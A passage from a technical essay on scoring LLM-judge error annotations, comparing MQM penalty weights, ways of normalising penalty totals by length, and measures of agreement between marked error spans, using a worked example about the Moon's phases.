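| Minor | Major | Critical | Average correlation |
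|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.271 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 0.052 |

They concluded that the first set gives the most stable scores, and used it for the rest of the study. The numbers don't support this conclusion, because it is unclear what they measure. A rank correlation compares how two rankings order the same items. Freitag and colleagues could use one because they ranked the same translation systems each time. This study has only one system, and its two samples contain different posts.

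Pairing posts from the two samples in the order they were drawn should give a correlation of about 0 under any weights, while sorting both lists before pairing should give one close to 1. Neither method would produce 0.27, and the description of the experiment doesn't include how the scores were paired.

The drop from 0.271 to 0.049 is also suspicious. The first and third sets differ only in whether a critical error has a weight of 10 or 15, so every post without a critical error has the same score under both. Such a small change should not make a stable ranking almost random.

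Even at face value, the experiment could provide little evidence about the 5-to-1 ratio, because three of the four sets share it. Because nobody ranked the translations by quality, a high correlation would only have shown that the scores were repeatable. Qian and colleagues also had a practical reason for choosing the first set, which is easier to accept. It gave scores between −100 and 0, which suits prompts that ask a model for a score out of 100.

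### Letting the judge set the price

Fixed weights allow only a few penalty sizes. *TIGERScore* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the judge choose a penalty for each error. The judge is a version of Llama 2 trained on about 42,000 examples of error analysis, most of them written by GPT-4. For each error it gives the location, the kind, an explanation and a penalty between 0.5 and 5 points, and the final score is the sum of the penalties. In the Moon answer, "28.5 days" might get a 2-point penalty, with no need to decide whether the error is major or minor. The permitted range still means that no error can count more than ten times as much as another.

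It makes sense to have a program add up the error weights. In the study by Qian and colleagues, a model listed one minor and one major error and gave a total of −2, but under the study's weights the total should have been −6.

Variable penalties can also reduce the effect of false alarms on the score. Jiang and colleagues ran the larger of their two models on reference texts, which should have had no errors. It deducted points from 79% of the reference translations, but 84% of them lost fewer than 2 points in total. The deductions were larger in mathematics, where about three quarters of the reference solutions lost 2 points or more.

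The disadvantage of setting each penalty separately is that the same error may lose 1 point in one answer and 3 in another. A reader who disagrees with the penalties also has to change them one by one, whereas with fixed weights, changing one number is enough.

It is hard to tell whether TIGERScore's freedom to set its own penalties improves its scores, because the main experiments compare it with other automatic scores and not with fixed weights applied to the same errors. The larger model's scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.37 with human ratings of translations and 0.33 with ratings of long answers to questions. (Kendall correlations tend to be lower than Spearman's.) But GPT-4 rated the long answers and also wrote the training examples, so the second figure partly measures how well the model imitates GPT-4.

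Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a problem that fixed weights also have. A long text often contains several errors, while a short one may be entirely wrong and be marked as a single error. If someone answered the Moon question with only "Earth's shadow", a judge might record one error and deduct 5 points, fewer than the 6 that answer B loses for its slips.

### Different prices for different kinds of error

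*LQM*, like the Moon example, leaves the category weights in the MQM formula at 1. Doubling the weight for factual errors would raise the Moon answer's total from 13 to 19, because the error about Earth's shadow would count for 10 points instead of 5, and "28.5 days" would count for 2 instead of 1.

*Some Grammatical Errors are Frequent, Others are Important* (2022) shows how to estimate such weights from data. People rated sentences from essays by learners of English, and the researchers fitted a linear regression to predict each rating from the number of errors of each type. Each coefficient estimates how much one more error of that type annoys a reader. The researchers found the coefficients hard to interpret and looked mainly at their order, so the results help to decide which grammatical errors should weigh more, but not how much more.

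A developer could apply this method to long answers by collecting ratings and counting the false, irrelevant, redundant and missing items in each answer. The regression would need many rated answers to separate the effects of errors that often occur together, such as a false statement and the omission of the true one. Like the penalty total, the method also assumes that the effects of errors add up.

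### When a falsehood costs more than silence

A formula that gives no credit for a missing point and no credit for a wrong one treats a cautious answer like a confidently false one. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, avoid this in GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. GAMUT uses a rubric instead of marked errors. For each point that an answer should make, an LLM judge decides whether the answer makes it (1 point), partly makes it (0.5), leaves it out (0) or contradicts it (−2). If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of points in these four groups, the score is

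$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

The original answer makes one of the four points expected for the earlier Moon question, omits one and contradicts two. Each contradiction counts double, so the answer scores (1 − 4)/(1 + 1 + 4), or −0.5. An answer that listed the phases but omitted the other three points would score 1/4, or 0.25.

Contradicting an expected point also lowers the score much more than omitting it when the answer is otherwise good. If an answer makes nine of ten expected points, omitting the tenth lowers the score from 1 to 0.9, while contradicting it lowers the score to 0.64, a drop about 3.6 times as large.

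The value of −2 determines how sure a model should be before it makes a claim. Stating a claim that is right with probability *p* gains *p* points on average and loses 2(1 − *p*), so it raises the expected score only if *p* is above two thirds. (The denominator shifts this threshold slightly.) The weight is easier to discuss as a threshold. A developer who wants a medical chatbot to state only what is at least 90% certain would need a value of −9.

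GAMUT also sorts the expected points into three tiers of importance and averages the tier scores with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An answer that covers only the essential points then gets roughly a passing score, and a long list of background details can't outweigh a few essential facts. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues give sensible reasons for these choices, but their main experiments don't compare them with other values.

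The penalty for contradictions can change which model ranks higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 52.1% of the expected points in full and Claude Opus 4.8 only 45.3%, but Gemini contradicted 5.9% of them, compared with 2.6% for Claude. Claude has the higher GAMUT score, 53.1 against 51.8. If contradictions counted as omissions, Gemini would lead by about 58 to 52, according to a rough calculation that ignores the tiers. Whether Claude's answers are better depends on how much worse a false statement is than an omission, and the benchmark's developers chose the penalty that represents this difference.

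### What would justify a weight

Expert preferences are the most obvious basis for a weight. The ratio of 4.8 to 1 comes closest to reflecting them, despite the tutorial. For long answers, a better test would show experts pairs like A and B and vary the number of minor errors until they change their preference. If most experts still preferred B when it had twelve minor errors, a major weight of 5 would be too low. None of the studies above ran such a test.

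A developer who has to repair the answers might care more about how much effort each error takes to correct. Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact*, recorded the keystrokes and eye movements of 13 professional translators and 10 students who corrected machine translations of English news articles into Dutch. Different kinds of error affected different measures of effort, such as editing time, pauses and the number of changes, so there is no single measure from which to derive a weight. Daems and colleagues gave each type of error a weight from 0 to 4, but they did so before measuring the effort.

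Weighting errors by the effort needed to correct them would also give some factual errors odd weights. Changing "28.5" to "29.5" takes one keystroke, no matter how badly the wrong number misleads an astronomer, while adding the missing eclipse explanation takes a sentence or two.

Harm to readers seems the best basis for weighting errors in answers, but it is hard to measure. Asking readers how they feel about an error is not enough, because their reactions may not match the harm it does. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), participants saw translations with different kinds of error and reported whether they would use the translator again. Language errors without consequences put them off about as much as meaning errors with consequences, and more than meaning errors without consequences.

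Readers react only to errors they notice, so someone who doesn't know why the Moon has phases will not be annoyed by a fluent explanation that wrongly attributes them to Earth's shadow. The ratings of learners' sentences have the same limitation. A direct test would be to give people answers with different errors and then check what they believe or decide afterwards. None of these studies derived penalty weights this way.

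Developers who train models on the marked errors have another option, which is to choose the weights that produce the best model. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) tried this with an English-to-French translation model. An automatic error detector labelled each word, and the model received a reward that depended on the label. COMET-22, an automatic measure of translation quality, gave these results:

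| Correct word | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |

The usual MQM weights, in the first row, did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning, which reached 86.01. The researchers attribute the third row's success to its gradual steps, but its positive rewards probably mattered too, since the second row has equally gradual steps and did no better than the MQM weights. Weights that work well as a training signal do not necessarily give fair scores.

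However the weights were chosen, a developer can recompute the scores with weights of 3, 5 and 10 for major errors. If one model beats another at all three, their ranking doesn't depend on which of these weights is used. If the order changes, as it does for answers A and B, the developer should report the change.

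## Turning a penalty total into a normalised score

The Moon answer has a penalty total of 13, which means little unless we know what totals a perfect answer and a worthless one would get. To put the total on a fixed scale, we have to choose the worst possible score and decide how many errors to allow in a longer text. Depending on the formula, the Moon answer's five errors can give it a score anywhere from below zero to 93.5 out of 100.

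### Capping the total

Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *XCOMET*, trained two models to grade translations. The models label each word fragment as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error, and neighbouring faulty fragments form an error span. The penalty total *P* adds 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 10 for each critical one. The score is

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{25 - P}{25}\right)$$

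A perfect translation scores 1, and any translation with 25 points or more scores 0. The Moon answer scores (25 − 13)/25, or 0.48. (In xCOMET itself, this number makes up only two ninths of the final score. The rest comes from scores that the model predicts directly.)

A cap of 25 suits single sentences, since 25 was the highest penalty Freitag and colleagues' scheme allowed for one segment. A long text can easily exceed it. Suppose someone asks two questions like the one about the Moon and gets a 400-word answer with twice as many errors of the same kinds. The penalty total is 26 and the score drops to 0, although the writing is no worse.

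In a forty-page report of 10,000 words, 25 typos, or one every 400 words, are enough for a score of 0. If the report also contained an invented finding, the score would still be 0. Guerreiro and colleagues used the same formula to convert human annotations into training scores, so a translation with 25 penalty points and one with 60 had the same target.

On any scale with a lowest grade, systems that make many errors can all end up at the bottom. *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that play patients in mental health interviews. LLM judges graded from 1 to 5 how well each simulated patient kept to the facts in its written profile, with deductions that depended on severity. Each interview had 25 turns, which gave the models many chances to invent a symptom. One judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gave two of the five systems averages of 1.000 and 1.007 over 30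 patient profiles. Nearly all of these two systems' interviews got the lowest grade, so it is impossible to tell from the grades which system invented more.

### Dividing by length

The obvious remedy is to allow more errors in longer texts. *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* gives the formula that WMT used in its 2023 competition on predicting translation quality:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{P}{n}$$

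Here *n* is the length of the translation in words, and the weights are again 1, 5 and 10. One example is a nine-word German translation of a headline about a government that retires 15 tax officials over graft charges. It says the government withdraws the officials, a major error (5 points), and leaves the word "graft" in English, a minor error (1 point). Its score is therefore 1 − 6/9, or 0.33.

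The Moon answer scores 1 − 13/200, or 0.935. Doubling both the text and the errors gives the same score, 1 − 26/400, so the formula does not saturate on long texts. But 0.935 is far too high, like the 0.92 that the same answer got from a claim list. The error about Earth's shadow lowers the score by only 0.025. In a 10,000-word report, an equally serious error would lower the score by 0.0005, which disappears when rounded to two decimal places.

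In short texts, by contrast, a single error can make the score negative. The two-word answer "Earth's shadow", with one major error, would score 1 − 5/2, or −1.5. The full answer contains the same error and four others, but scores 0.935. Some tools prevent negative scores. The translation platform translate5, for example, uses the same calculation for each segment but replaces anything below 0 with 0.

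Dividing the penalty by the answer's length can let an error raise the score. Without the 14-word sentence about the Apollo landings, the Moon answer would have 12 penalty points in 186 words and score 0.9355. With the irrelevant sentence it scores 0.9350, a drop of only 0.0005. If the sentence were two words longer and had the same penalty, it would raise the score. A faulty sentence raises the score whenever it has fewer penalty points per word than the rest of the text.

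Translators can avoid this problem by counting the words in the source text, which Lommel and colleagues describe as the usual practice. Padding a translation then doesn't improve its score. An answer to a question has no source text, but a developer could divide the penalty total by the length of a reference answer or by a fixed length that suits the question.

Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results also amounts to dividing by length. If we apply the cap of 25 to each of the Moon answer's eleven sentences, seven score 1, the one about Earth's shadow scores 0.8, and the other three score 0.96. The average is 0.97, even higher than 0.935, partly because the missing eclipse explanation belongs to no sentence and so adds no penalty.

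### Tying the scale to an acceptance threshold

The MQM Council, the group that maintains the MQM framework, calls the length-divided formula the raw score and usually multiplies it by 100. A major error counts as five words however many words it covers, so the raw score is not literally the share of the text that is correct, although Lommel and colleagues describe it that way. The Moon answer's score of 93.5, for example, is not a useful measure of how much of its text is correct.

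The main complaint about the raw score is that it is hard to interpret. A client might accept a legal translation only if it scores at least 99.5, and a technical help text only if it scores at least 97.2. A score of 93.5 sounds good but would fail both by a wide margin. Nearly all the differences that matter fall within the last few points below 100, and the passing mark depends on the kind of text.

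In April 2024, the Council published a calibrated version. The client first decides how many penalty points *A* are acceptable in a text of *R* words, usually 1,000, and picks a round number *T* as the passing mark. The score is

$$\text{score} = 100 - \frac{P \cdot R}{n} \cdot \frac{100 - T}{A}$$

The first fraction is the penalty total per 1,000 words, which is 65 for the Moon answer. The second rescales this total so that a text with exactly the acceptable number of points scores *T*. In one of Lommel and colleagues' examples, the client accepts 20 points per 1,000 words and sets the passing mark *T* at 85. A text with 15.6 points per 1,000 words scores 100 − 15.6 × 15/20, or 88.3, and passes.

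The Moon answer's score depends heavily on the tolerance. With a passing mark of 90 in each case, it would be:

| Tolerance | Acceptable points per 1,000 words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal translation | 5 | −30 |
| The Council's sample scorecard | 10 | 35 |
| Technical help between users | 28 | 77 |

The answer fails under all three tolerances, and the calibrated scores show by how much, which makes them easier to interpret than 93.5. But the calculation still divides by length, so doubling both the text and the errors leaves the score unchanged, and a serious error in a long text can still have little effect on it. For any one tolerance, calibration leaves the ranking of texts unchanged. Smartling's *What is MQM*, a guide to a commercial translation platform, explains that changing the acceptable points moves the passing marks of the raw and calibrated scores together.

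Calibration is therefore most useful when someone has to accept or reject a text. *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), a tutorial on MQM scoring, describes that decision as the ultimate goal of an evaluation. A developer who only wants to know which of two AI models writes better answers doesn't need a passing mark.

The tolerance should come from evidence about what people accept. Lommel and colleagues describe an organisation whose evaluators had marked errors for years but judged acceptability by overall impression. To find its tolerance, the organisation calculated how many errors, on average, separated acceptable from unacceptable translations, tried several sets of weights, and tested the best set on new translations. Evaluators also noted whether they agreed with each result.

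A developer could do the same with a few hundred answers that readers have accepted or rejected, but a threshold based only on the number of errors may not work. In the organisation's old records, evaluators had rejected some translations with two or three errors and accepted others with twenty, so no such threshold could have reproduced their decisions.

(The Moon answer is also shorter than the 250 words that Lommel and colleagues consider the minimum for this kind of scoring. They make an exception when the evaluator marks the whole text and not just a sample, as here. The exception no longer applies if a developer uses the answer to judge the model that wrote it. A model that makes five minor errors per 1,000 words makes one per 200 words on average. If the errors are independent, about 37% of its 200-word answers contain none and 26% contain two or more. One answer is therefore far too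 little to assess the model.)

### Does tolerance grow with length?

Dividing by length assumes that readers accept ten times as many errors in a text ten times as long. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations whose evaluators disagreed. They would fail a one-page translation for a single major mistranslation and wanted to fail a seven-page translation for three or four, even though the formula allowed that many. The scores were too harsh on short texts and too lenient on long ones.

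One proposed explanation is priming. A reader who has seen two errors on one page and two on the next starts to notice errors more, and concludes that the document has too many.

In 2024, Lommel and colleagues therefore proposed a scoring model in which tolerance grows with the logarithm of length. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, developed it further. The number of acceptable penalty points in a text of *n* words is

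$$E(n) = a \ln(1 + bn)$$

The constant *a* sets how tolerant the client is overall, and *b* sets how quickly the curve flattens. An ordinary logarithmic trend line from a spreadsheet would not start at zero, but this curve does, because an empty text may contain no errors. A client can find both constants by naming the acceptable number of points for two different lengths. If these are 2 points in 250 words and 5 points in 1,000 words, *a* is about 3.69 and *b* about 0.00288. The score is then

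$$\text{score} = 100 - (100 - T)\,\frac{P}{E(n)}$$

A text whose penalty total exactly equals its allowance scores *T*, as in the calibrated formula. If *E*(*n*) were a straight line through zero, the two formulas would be identical.

To compare the two formulas on the Moon answer, we can keep this *b* and choose *a* so that both allow 10 penalty points in 1,000 words, with a passing mark of 90. For 200 words, the linear formula allows 2 points and the non-linear one allows 3.4, so the Moon answer scores 35 under the first and 61 under the second. If the text and the errors both double, the linear score stays at 35 but the non-linear score drops to 54. For a 10,000-word report, the linear formula allows 100 points and the non-linear one only 25. A report of that length with 50 minor errors passes under the linear formula, with a score of 95, but fails under the non-linear one, with 80.

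The curve rests on a survey of quality managers at three large companies that buy translations. Gladkoff and colleagues asked them how many minor errors they would accept in texts of between 1 and 20 pages, in random order. For one client, the acceptable numbers were:

| Pages | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable minor errors | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

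A logarithmic curve explains 94% of the variation in these answers, compared with 4% for a straight line through zero. Up to five pages, however, the client accepted exactly one error per page, as a straight line predicts. The straight line fits poorly because of the longer texts, especially the 20-page one. The survey therefore gives good reason to doubt that tolerance rises in proportion to length in long documents, but much less reason to prefer a curve for texts of 500 to 1,250 words.

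The questions may also have influenced the answers. Gladkoff and colleagues told the managers not to calculate or scale up from their usual thresholds. This was meant to stop them from repeating a formula they used every day, but it also hinted that the researchers did not want a proportional answer. The managers were also imagining texts rather than reading them. Gladkoff and colleagues acknowledge that they had few respondents and no blind test, and that the curve may fit major errors less well. They report one case in which the curve matched a decision about a real text. Reviewers had rejected a 5,000-word marketing translation with 23 minor errors, which passed under the linear formula but exceeded the logarithmic limit of 16.

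Their theoretical argument is weaker. They cite the Weber–Fechner law, a psychological finding that people notice an added stimulus less when there is already a lot of it. By that law, the fifteenth typo in a report should bother readers less than the first, which is a reason to tolerate more errors in a long text, not fewer. Their other argument, that each error uses up some of the reader's limited attention, supports the curve better.

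A non-linear score also depends on how the text is divided. Suppose a 10,000-word report has ten chapters of equal length, each with eight minor errors. Every chapter passes with 92 when scored separately, but the report as a whole fails with 68. The failing score may be right for a document that one person reads from beginning to end, but few people read a long reference report that way. A linear formula gives the same result whether the chapters are scored together or separately.

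### A ceiling for serious errors

None of these formulas guarantees that one serious error will noticeably lower the score of a long text. Many translation companies therefore add a rule that a single critical error fails the whole text. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a more gradual version of this rule into its score. The benchmark tests software that converts scanned pages and PDFs into text and tables. Programs, not LLM judges, find the errors by comparing the output with a correct version of the page.

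Doulcet and colleagues began with the effect that each error should have. An error that could mislead a reader, such as a wrong amount in a table, is critical and must lower an otherwise perfect score by at least 10 points out of 100, however long the page is. A major error, such as a missing value that leaves a visible gap, must lower it by at least 5. Harmless differences in format must cost nothing. (For a minor error, the permitted range is 1 to 25 points. A program that deducted 20 points for a typo and 10 for a reversed negation would therefore comply, which can hardly be the intention.)

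The score for a page is the lower of two numbers:

$$\text{score} = \min(m,\ c)$$

The number *m* measures how much of the page's content the software recovered. The number *c* is a ceiling, which starts at 100 and drops with each error according to its severity. (Doulcet and colleagues call it a severity cap. It limits the score from above, unlike the cap of 25 in xCOMET, which limits the penalty total.)

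Whether the ceiling or the content score decides the final score depends partly on the length of the text. In an insurance notice of 56 tokens, changing "30 days" to "60 days" lowers the ceiling to 90 and the content score to 83.2, so the notice scores 83.2. On a long page, the same change would barely affect the content score, and the ceiling would limit the final score to 90. In another case, a product invented a whole table of percentages. An older measure, which checks many small requirements and counts them all equally, gave both this output and a correct one 98.6. *ParseBench-2* gave the output with the invented table 58.7 and the correct one 100.

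On a page with many errors, the ceiling could soon reach zero, as the score can under xCOMET's cap. Doulcet and colleagues therefore limit some of the deductions. Errors of the same severity in three or more cells of one table column count as one error. Text in the wrong order can lower the ceiling by at most 30 points in total, because the words are all still there. W3C's terminology for MQM has a similar option that counts repeated instances of the same error at a reduced rate. If a long answer about the Moon used the figure of 28.5 days in ten places, this option would make the penalty smaller than for ten different errors.

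To test the scores, Doulcet and colleagues made single changes to correct pages and checked whether each score dropped by the required amount. They rated each score on a scale where 100 means full agreement with their requirements. For tables, the content score alone reached 50.0, the ceiling alone reached 87.5, and a score that took the lower of the two values reached 87.8. The figures for ordinary text were 52.2, 88.3 and 88.5, so in both cases nearly all of the combined score's agreement seems to come from the ceiling.

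However, these tests favour the ceiling. Each test page had only one change, so the tests could not show how well the score handles pages with many errors. Doulcet and colleagues also used the tests to develop the scores, and they set the requirements by their own judgement. They work for LlamaIndex, whose product came first in the benchmark.

The idea is easy to apply to answers, where *m* could be the coverage score from WIMPE, the share of expected points that an answer makes. The Moon answer's coverage was 22 out of 100. Its errors about Earth's shadow and "28.5 days" are both critical under Doulcet and colleagues' definition, because they can mislead a reader. The missing eclipse explanation is major, and the other two errors are minor. If we deduct 10 points for each critical error, 5 for each major one and 1 for each minor one, the ceiling is 73. The answer scores 22, the lower of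 coverage and ceiling.

Taking the lower number also avoids some double counting. A false explanation lowers both the coverage and the ceiling, but only one of them determines the score. The disadvantage is that the higher number has no effect on the score. The Moon answer would still score 22 if the Apollo sentence were removed and the length of the cycle corrected, unless the correction also raised its coverage.

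### Four tests

We can compare the formulas by asking whether another error always lowers the score, whether length alone changes it, whether a serious error in a long text can have little effect on it, and whether scores for different texts are comparable. All scores in the table are on a scale to 100. The calibrated and non-linear formulas allow 10 penalty points per 1,000 words, with a passing mark of 90. The fourth column assumes a 10,000-word report whose only error is a false finding, which counts as major in the first four formulas and critical in the last.

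| Formula | Does another error lower the score? | Moon answer, then text and errors doubled | Report with one false finding | Are scores comparable across texts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped at 25 | Only up to 25 points | 48, then 0 | 80 | Only at similar lengths |
| Length-divided | Not if it adds enough words | 93.5, then 93.5 | 99.95 | Yes, but only as error rates |
| Calibrated linear | Not if it adds enough words | 35, then 35 | 99.5 | Yes, if the tolerances are right |
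| Non-linear | Not if it adds enough words | 61, then 54 | 98 | Yes, if the texts are divided in the same way |
| Lower of coverage and ceiling | Only if it lowers the smaller number | 22, then 22 | 90 | Yes, if the lists of expected points are equally demanding |

No formula based only on the penalty total and the length can be neutral about length in every sense. You might want the score to stay the same when the writer adds correct sentences, since the errors are still there, and also when the text and its errors both double, since the writing is no worse. A formula that did both would have to ignore the penalty total. Doubling the 200-word Moon answer and its errors would raise the penalty from 13 points to 26 without changing the score, and cutting correct sentences until the text was back to 200 words would not change the score either. A 200-word answer with 26 penalty points would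 therefore score the same as one with 13.

A developer therefore has to choose whether the score should stay the same when a writer adds correct text, as it does with the capped formula, or when text and errors both double, as it does with the length-divided and calibrated formulas. The non-linear formula is a compromise in which adding correct text raises the score somewhat and doubling both text and errors lowers it somewhat. For answers to questions, a score that stays the same when correct text is added seems better, because the user wanted an answer, not a certain number of words. For a translation, an error rate makes more sense because the length depends on the source.

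Only the cap and the ceiling make the false finding clearly visible in the report's score. The cap does this only when the report has few other errors, because 20 typos would also bring the score down to 0. Even the non-linear formula, which is meant to be strict with long texts, gives the report 98 and passes it. A developer who uses any of the three formulas that adjust for length should show the number of major errors next to the score.

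Comparing scores across questions also requires a sensible zero. If a model replied to the Moon question with "I don't know", a judge might record three major omissions, for 15 points. With a cap of 25, that reply scores 0.40, only a little below the Moon answer's 0.48. We could rescale the scores so that the refusal gets 0 and a perfect answer still gets 1. The Moon answer would then score 0.08/0.60, or 0.13, because it is only slightly better than the refusal. Any answer with a larger penalty than the refusal would get a negative score. But the refusal's score depends on how many parts the question has, so the developer would have to calculate a new zero for each question.

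If two models answer the same question, a developer can avoid most of these choices by comparing the penalty totals directly. An answer with 6 penalty points is better than one with 13 if the weights are right and the judge marked both answers equally thoroughly. Normalisation is necessary only when the developer averages results over questions that need answers of very different lengths. Without it, a few long reports could contribute more penalty points than hundreds of short answers and largely determine which model ranks higher.

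## How agreement between two sets of marked errors is measured

The scores described so far don't test whether an LLM judge marks the right passages. To test this, researchers compare its marks with a reference annotation, usually made by humans. The result depends heavily on which measure they choose. In the tests below, one judge ranks first under one measure and last under another.

### No fixed list to agree on

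Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two people labeling the same items, measures how much more often they agree than they would by chance. It would work for a claim list, because both annotators label the same 25 claims. Kasner and colleagues point out that it doesn't fit error spans, because annotators choose how many errors to mark and where each one begins and ends.

A program could create a fixed list by treating every character as an item, either marked or unmarked. But most characters in a long answer are unmarked. Two annotators who each mark a different 20-character passage in a 1,000-character answer agree on 96% of the characters, although they agree on no error. Kappa corrects for this, but it doesn't measure whether the annotators marked the same number of errors. If one annotator marks "Earth's shadow" as one major error and another marks each word as a major error, they mark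 almost the same characters, but the penalties are 5 and 10 points.

### One sentence, two annotators

Suppose an answer contains the sentence "Earth's shadow causes the phases, which repeat every 28.5 days." Anna marks "Earth's shadow causes the phases" (32 characters) and "28.5 days" (9 characters). Ben marks "Earth's shadow" (14 characters) and the same "28.5 days". We can treat Anna's marks as the reference and Ben's as the judge's.

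Under exact matching, two marks match only if they begin and end at the same characters. One of Ben's two marks matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. If sharing a single character is enough, both marks match and F1 is 1.

Character-level F1 counts marked characters rather than separate marks. Anna also marked all 23 characters that Ben marked, so his precision is 1. She marked 41 in total, so his recall is 23/41, or 0.56, and his F1 is 0.72. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of characters that both marked by the number that at least one of them marked, which also gives 23/41, or 0.56.

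Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, propose a measure called "match with partial overlap and partial credit", or MPP. A program pairs the judge's marks with overlapping reference marks, using each mark at most once, and calculates the overlap separately for each pair:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{(j,r)} \frac{|j \cap r|}{|j|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(j,r)} \frac{|j \cap r|}{|r|}$$

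Here |*J*| is the number of marks the judge made, |*R*| is the number in the reference, and each fraction inside the sums is a ratio of character counts. If several pairings are possible, the program uses the one with the highest F1. Ben's precision is 1. His recall is the average of 14/32 and 1, or 0.72, so his F1 is 0.84.

The gamma coefficient also allows for agreement by chance. A program aligns the two sets of marks as well as it can and calculates a disorder, which grows with the differences in position and category. The coefficient is

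$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disorder}}{\text{expected disorder}}$$

The expected disorder is what randomly placed marks would produce. Gamma is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it has no lower limit. The usual definition of positional disorder for a pair adds the difference between the two starts to the difference between the two ends, divides the sum by the combined length of the two marks, and squares the result. For Anna and Ben's first pair, that is (18/46)², or 0.153. The second pair has no disorder, so the average is 0.077. If the expected disorder were 0.5, gamma would be 0.85, and if it were 0.2, gamma would be 0.62. A single sentence therefore has no fixed gamma, because the value depends on how the program estimates chance. Unlike the other measures, gamma can also give some credit for marks that are close but don't overlap, such as "28.5" and "days".

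| Measure | Anna and Ben's agreement |
|---|---|
| Exact matching, F1 | 0.50 |
| Any overlap, F1 | 1.00 |
| Character-level F1 | 0.72 |
| Intersection over union | 0.56 |
| MPP, F1 | 0.84 |
| Gamma | 0.62 or 0.85, depending on the chance level |

### Long marks and tiny marks

Nobody knows the true ranking of LLM judges, so researchers can't test an agreement measure by checking whether it ranks them correctly. Perrella and colleagues instead made the judges' marks worse and checked whether the measure gave them lower scores. They had four LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 235b, mark errors in translations from WMT's 2022 to 2024 test sets, and then extended every mark at both ends.

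The longer marks were less precise, but F1 rose when any overlap counted as a match. A judge could exploit this by marking a whole sentence whenever it suspected an error. MPP and exact matching both gave lower scores, as they should. The exact-match score fell almost to zero when marks were only a few characters too long, which seems too strict because human annotators often disagree about boundaries.

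WMT's competitions from 2023 to 2025 counted characters, which gives long errors more influence than short ones. In the example, a judge that finds only the error about Earth's shadow has a character-level recall of 32/41, or 0.78, while one that finds only "28.5 days" has a recall of 0.22. MPP gives both judges 0.50. The longer error happens to be the more serious one here, but the irrelevant Apollo sentence in the original Moon answer is longer than either and has a penalty of only one point. Perrella and colleagues argue that a measure of agreement should count every error equally, because MQM bases an error's penalty on its severity and not its length.

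Counting characters also ignores the number of marks. Suppose a judge marked each of the 41 characters Anna marked as a separate error. WMT's 2025 measure would give the judge a perfect score, but the judge's penalty total would be 169 instead of 6, with 5 points for each character of the major error and 1 for each character of the minor one. MPP can pair only two of the 41 marks and gives the judge an F1 of 0.06.

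A drawback of using each mark only once is that if Ben had put one long mark over the whole sentence, MPP would pair it with only one of Anna's errors, although it covers both. Perrella and colleagues accept that whether to use each mark only once depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to highlight doubtful passages for a human editor may not care whether a passage contains one error or two, but a penalty total depends on the number of errors.

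### Averaging over many texts

A test usually covers thousands of texts, and there are two ways to combine the results. Macro-averaging calculates F1 for each text and takes the mean. Micro-averaging pools the marks from all the texts and calculates F1 once.

Suppose a test has ten answers, five with one error each and five with none. One judge marks nothing. Another finds all five errors but also marks one false error in every answer. By convention, a judge's F1 on an error-free text is 1 if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything.

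| Judge | Macro-averaged F1 | Micro-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Marks nothing | 0.50 | 0 |
| Finds every error, with ten false alarms | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Macro-averaging gives the higher score to the judge that marks no errors. Perrella and colleagues found the same effect in real data, where 19% to 77% of the translations in a test set had no marked errors. When they deleted some of the judges' marks at random, the macro-averaged scores rose and the micro-averaged scores fell. Deleting all marks from texts in which the judge had found only one error raised the macro-averaged scores even further.

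They also ranked 13 judges on the WMT 2025 translations from English into Korean and from Japanese into Chinese. These are the ranks of four of them:

| Judge | Exact, micro | WMT 2025 measure, micro | MPP, micro | MPP, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235b | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 11 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Yeom and colleagues' main entry | 8 | 13 | 10 | 2 |
| AutoLQA41 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 1 |

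AutoLQA41, which found only about 6% of the marked errors, ranks last with micro-averaged MPP and first with macro-averaged MPP.

Perrella and colleagues recommend MPP with micro-averaging. Their experiments give convincing evidence against macro-averaging and against counting any overlap as a match. Their tests with damaged judges did not include WMT's measure, so the case for MPP over counting characters depends on the argument about length. Micro-averaging gives texts with many errors more influence. One report with 100 errors counts as much as 100 reports with one error each, so a few terrible reports could largely determine how good a judge appears.

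### When one mark lies inside another

Ben's marks all lie within Anna's, and neither of them is obviously wrong. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, studied such cases in question answering rather than translation. Their data came from Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition to find false or unsupported passages in LLM answers in 14 languages.

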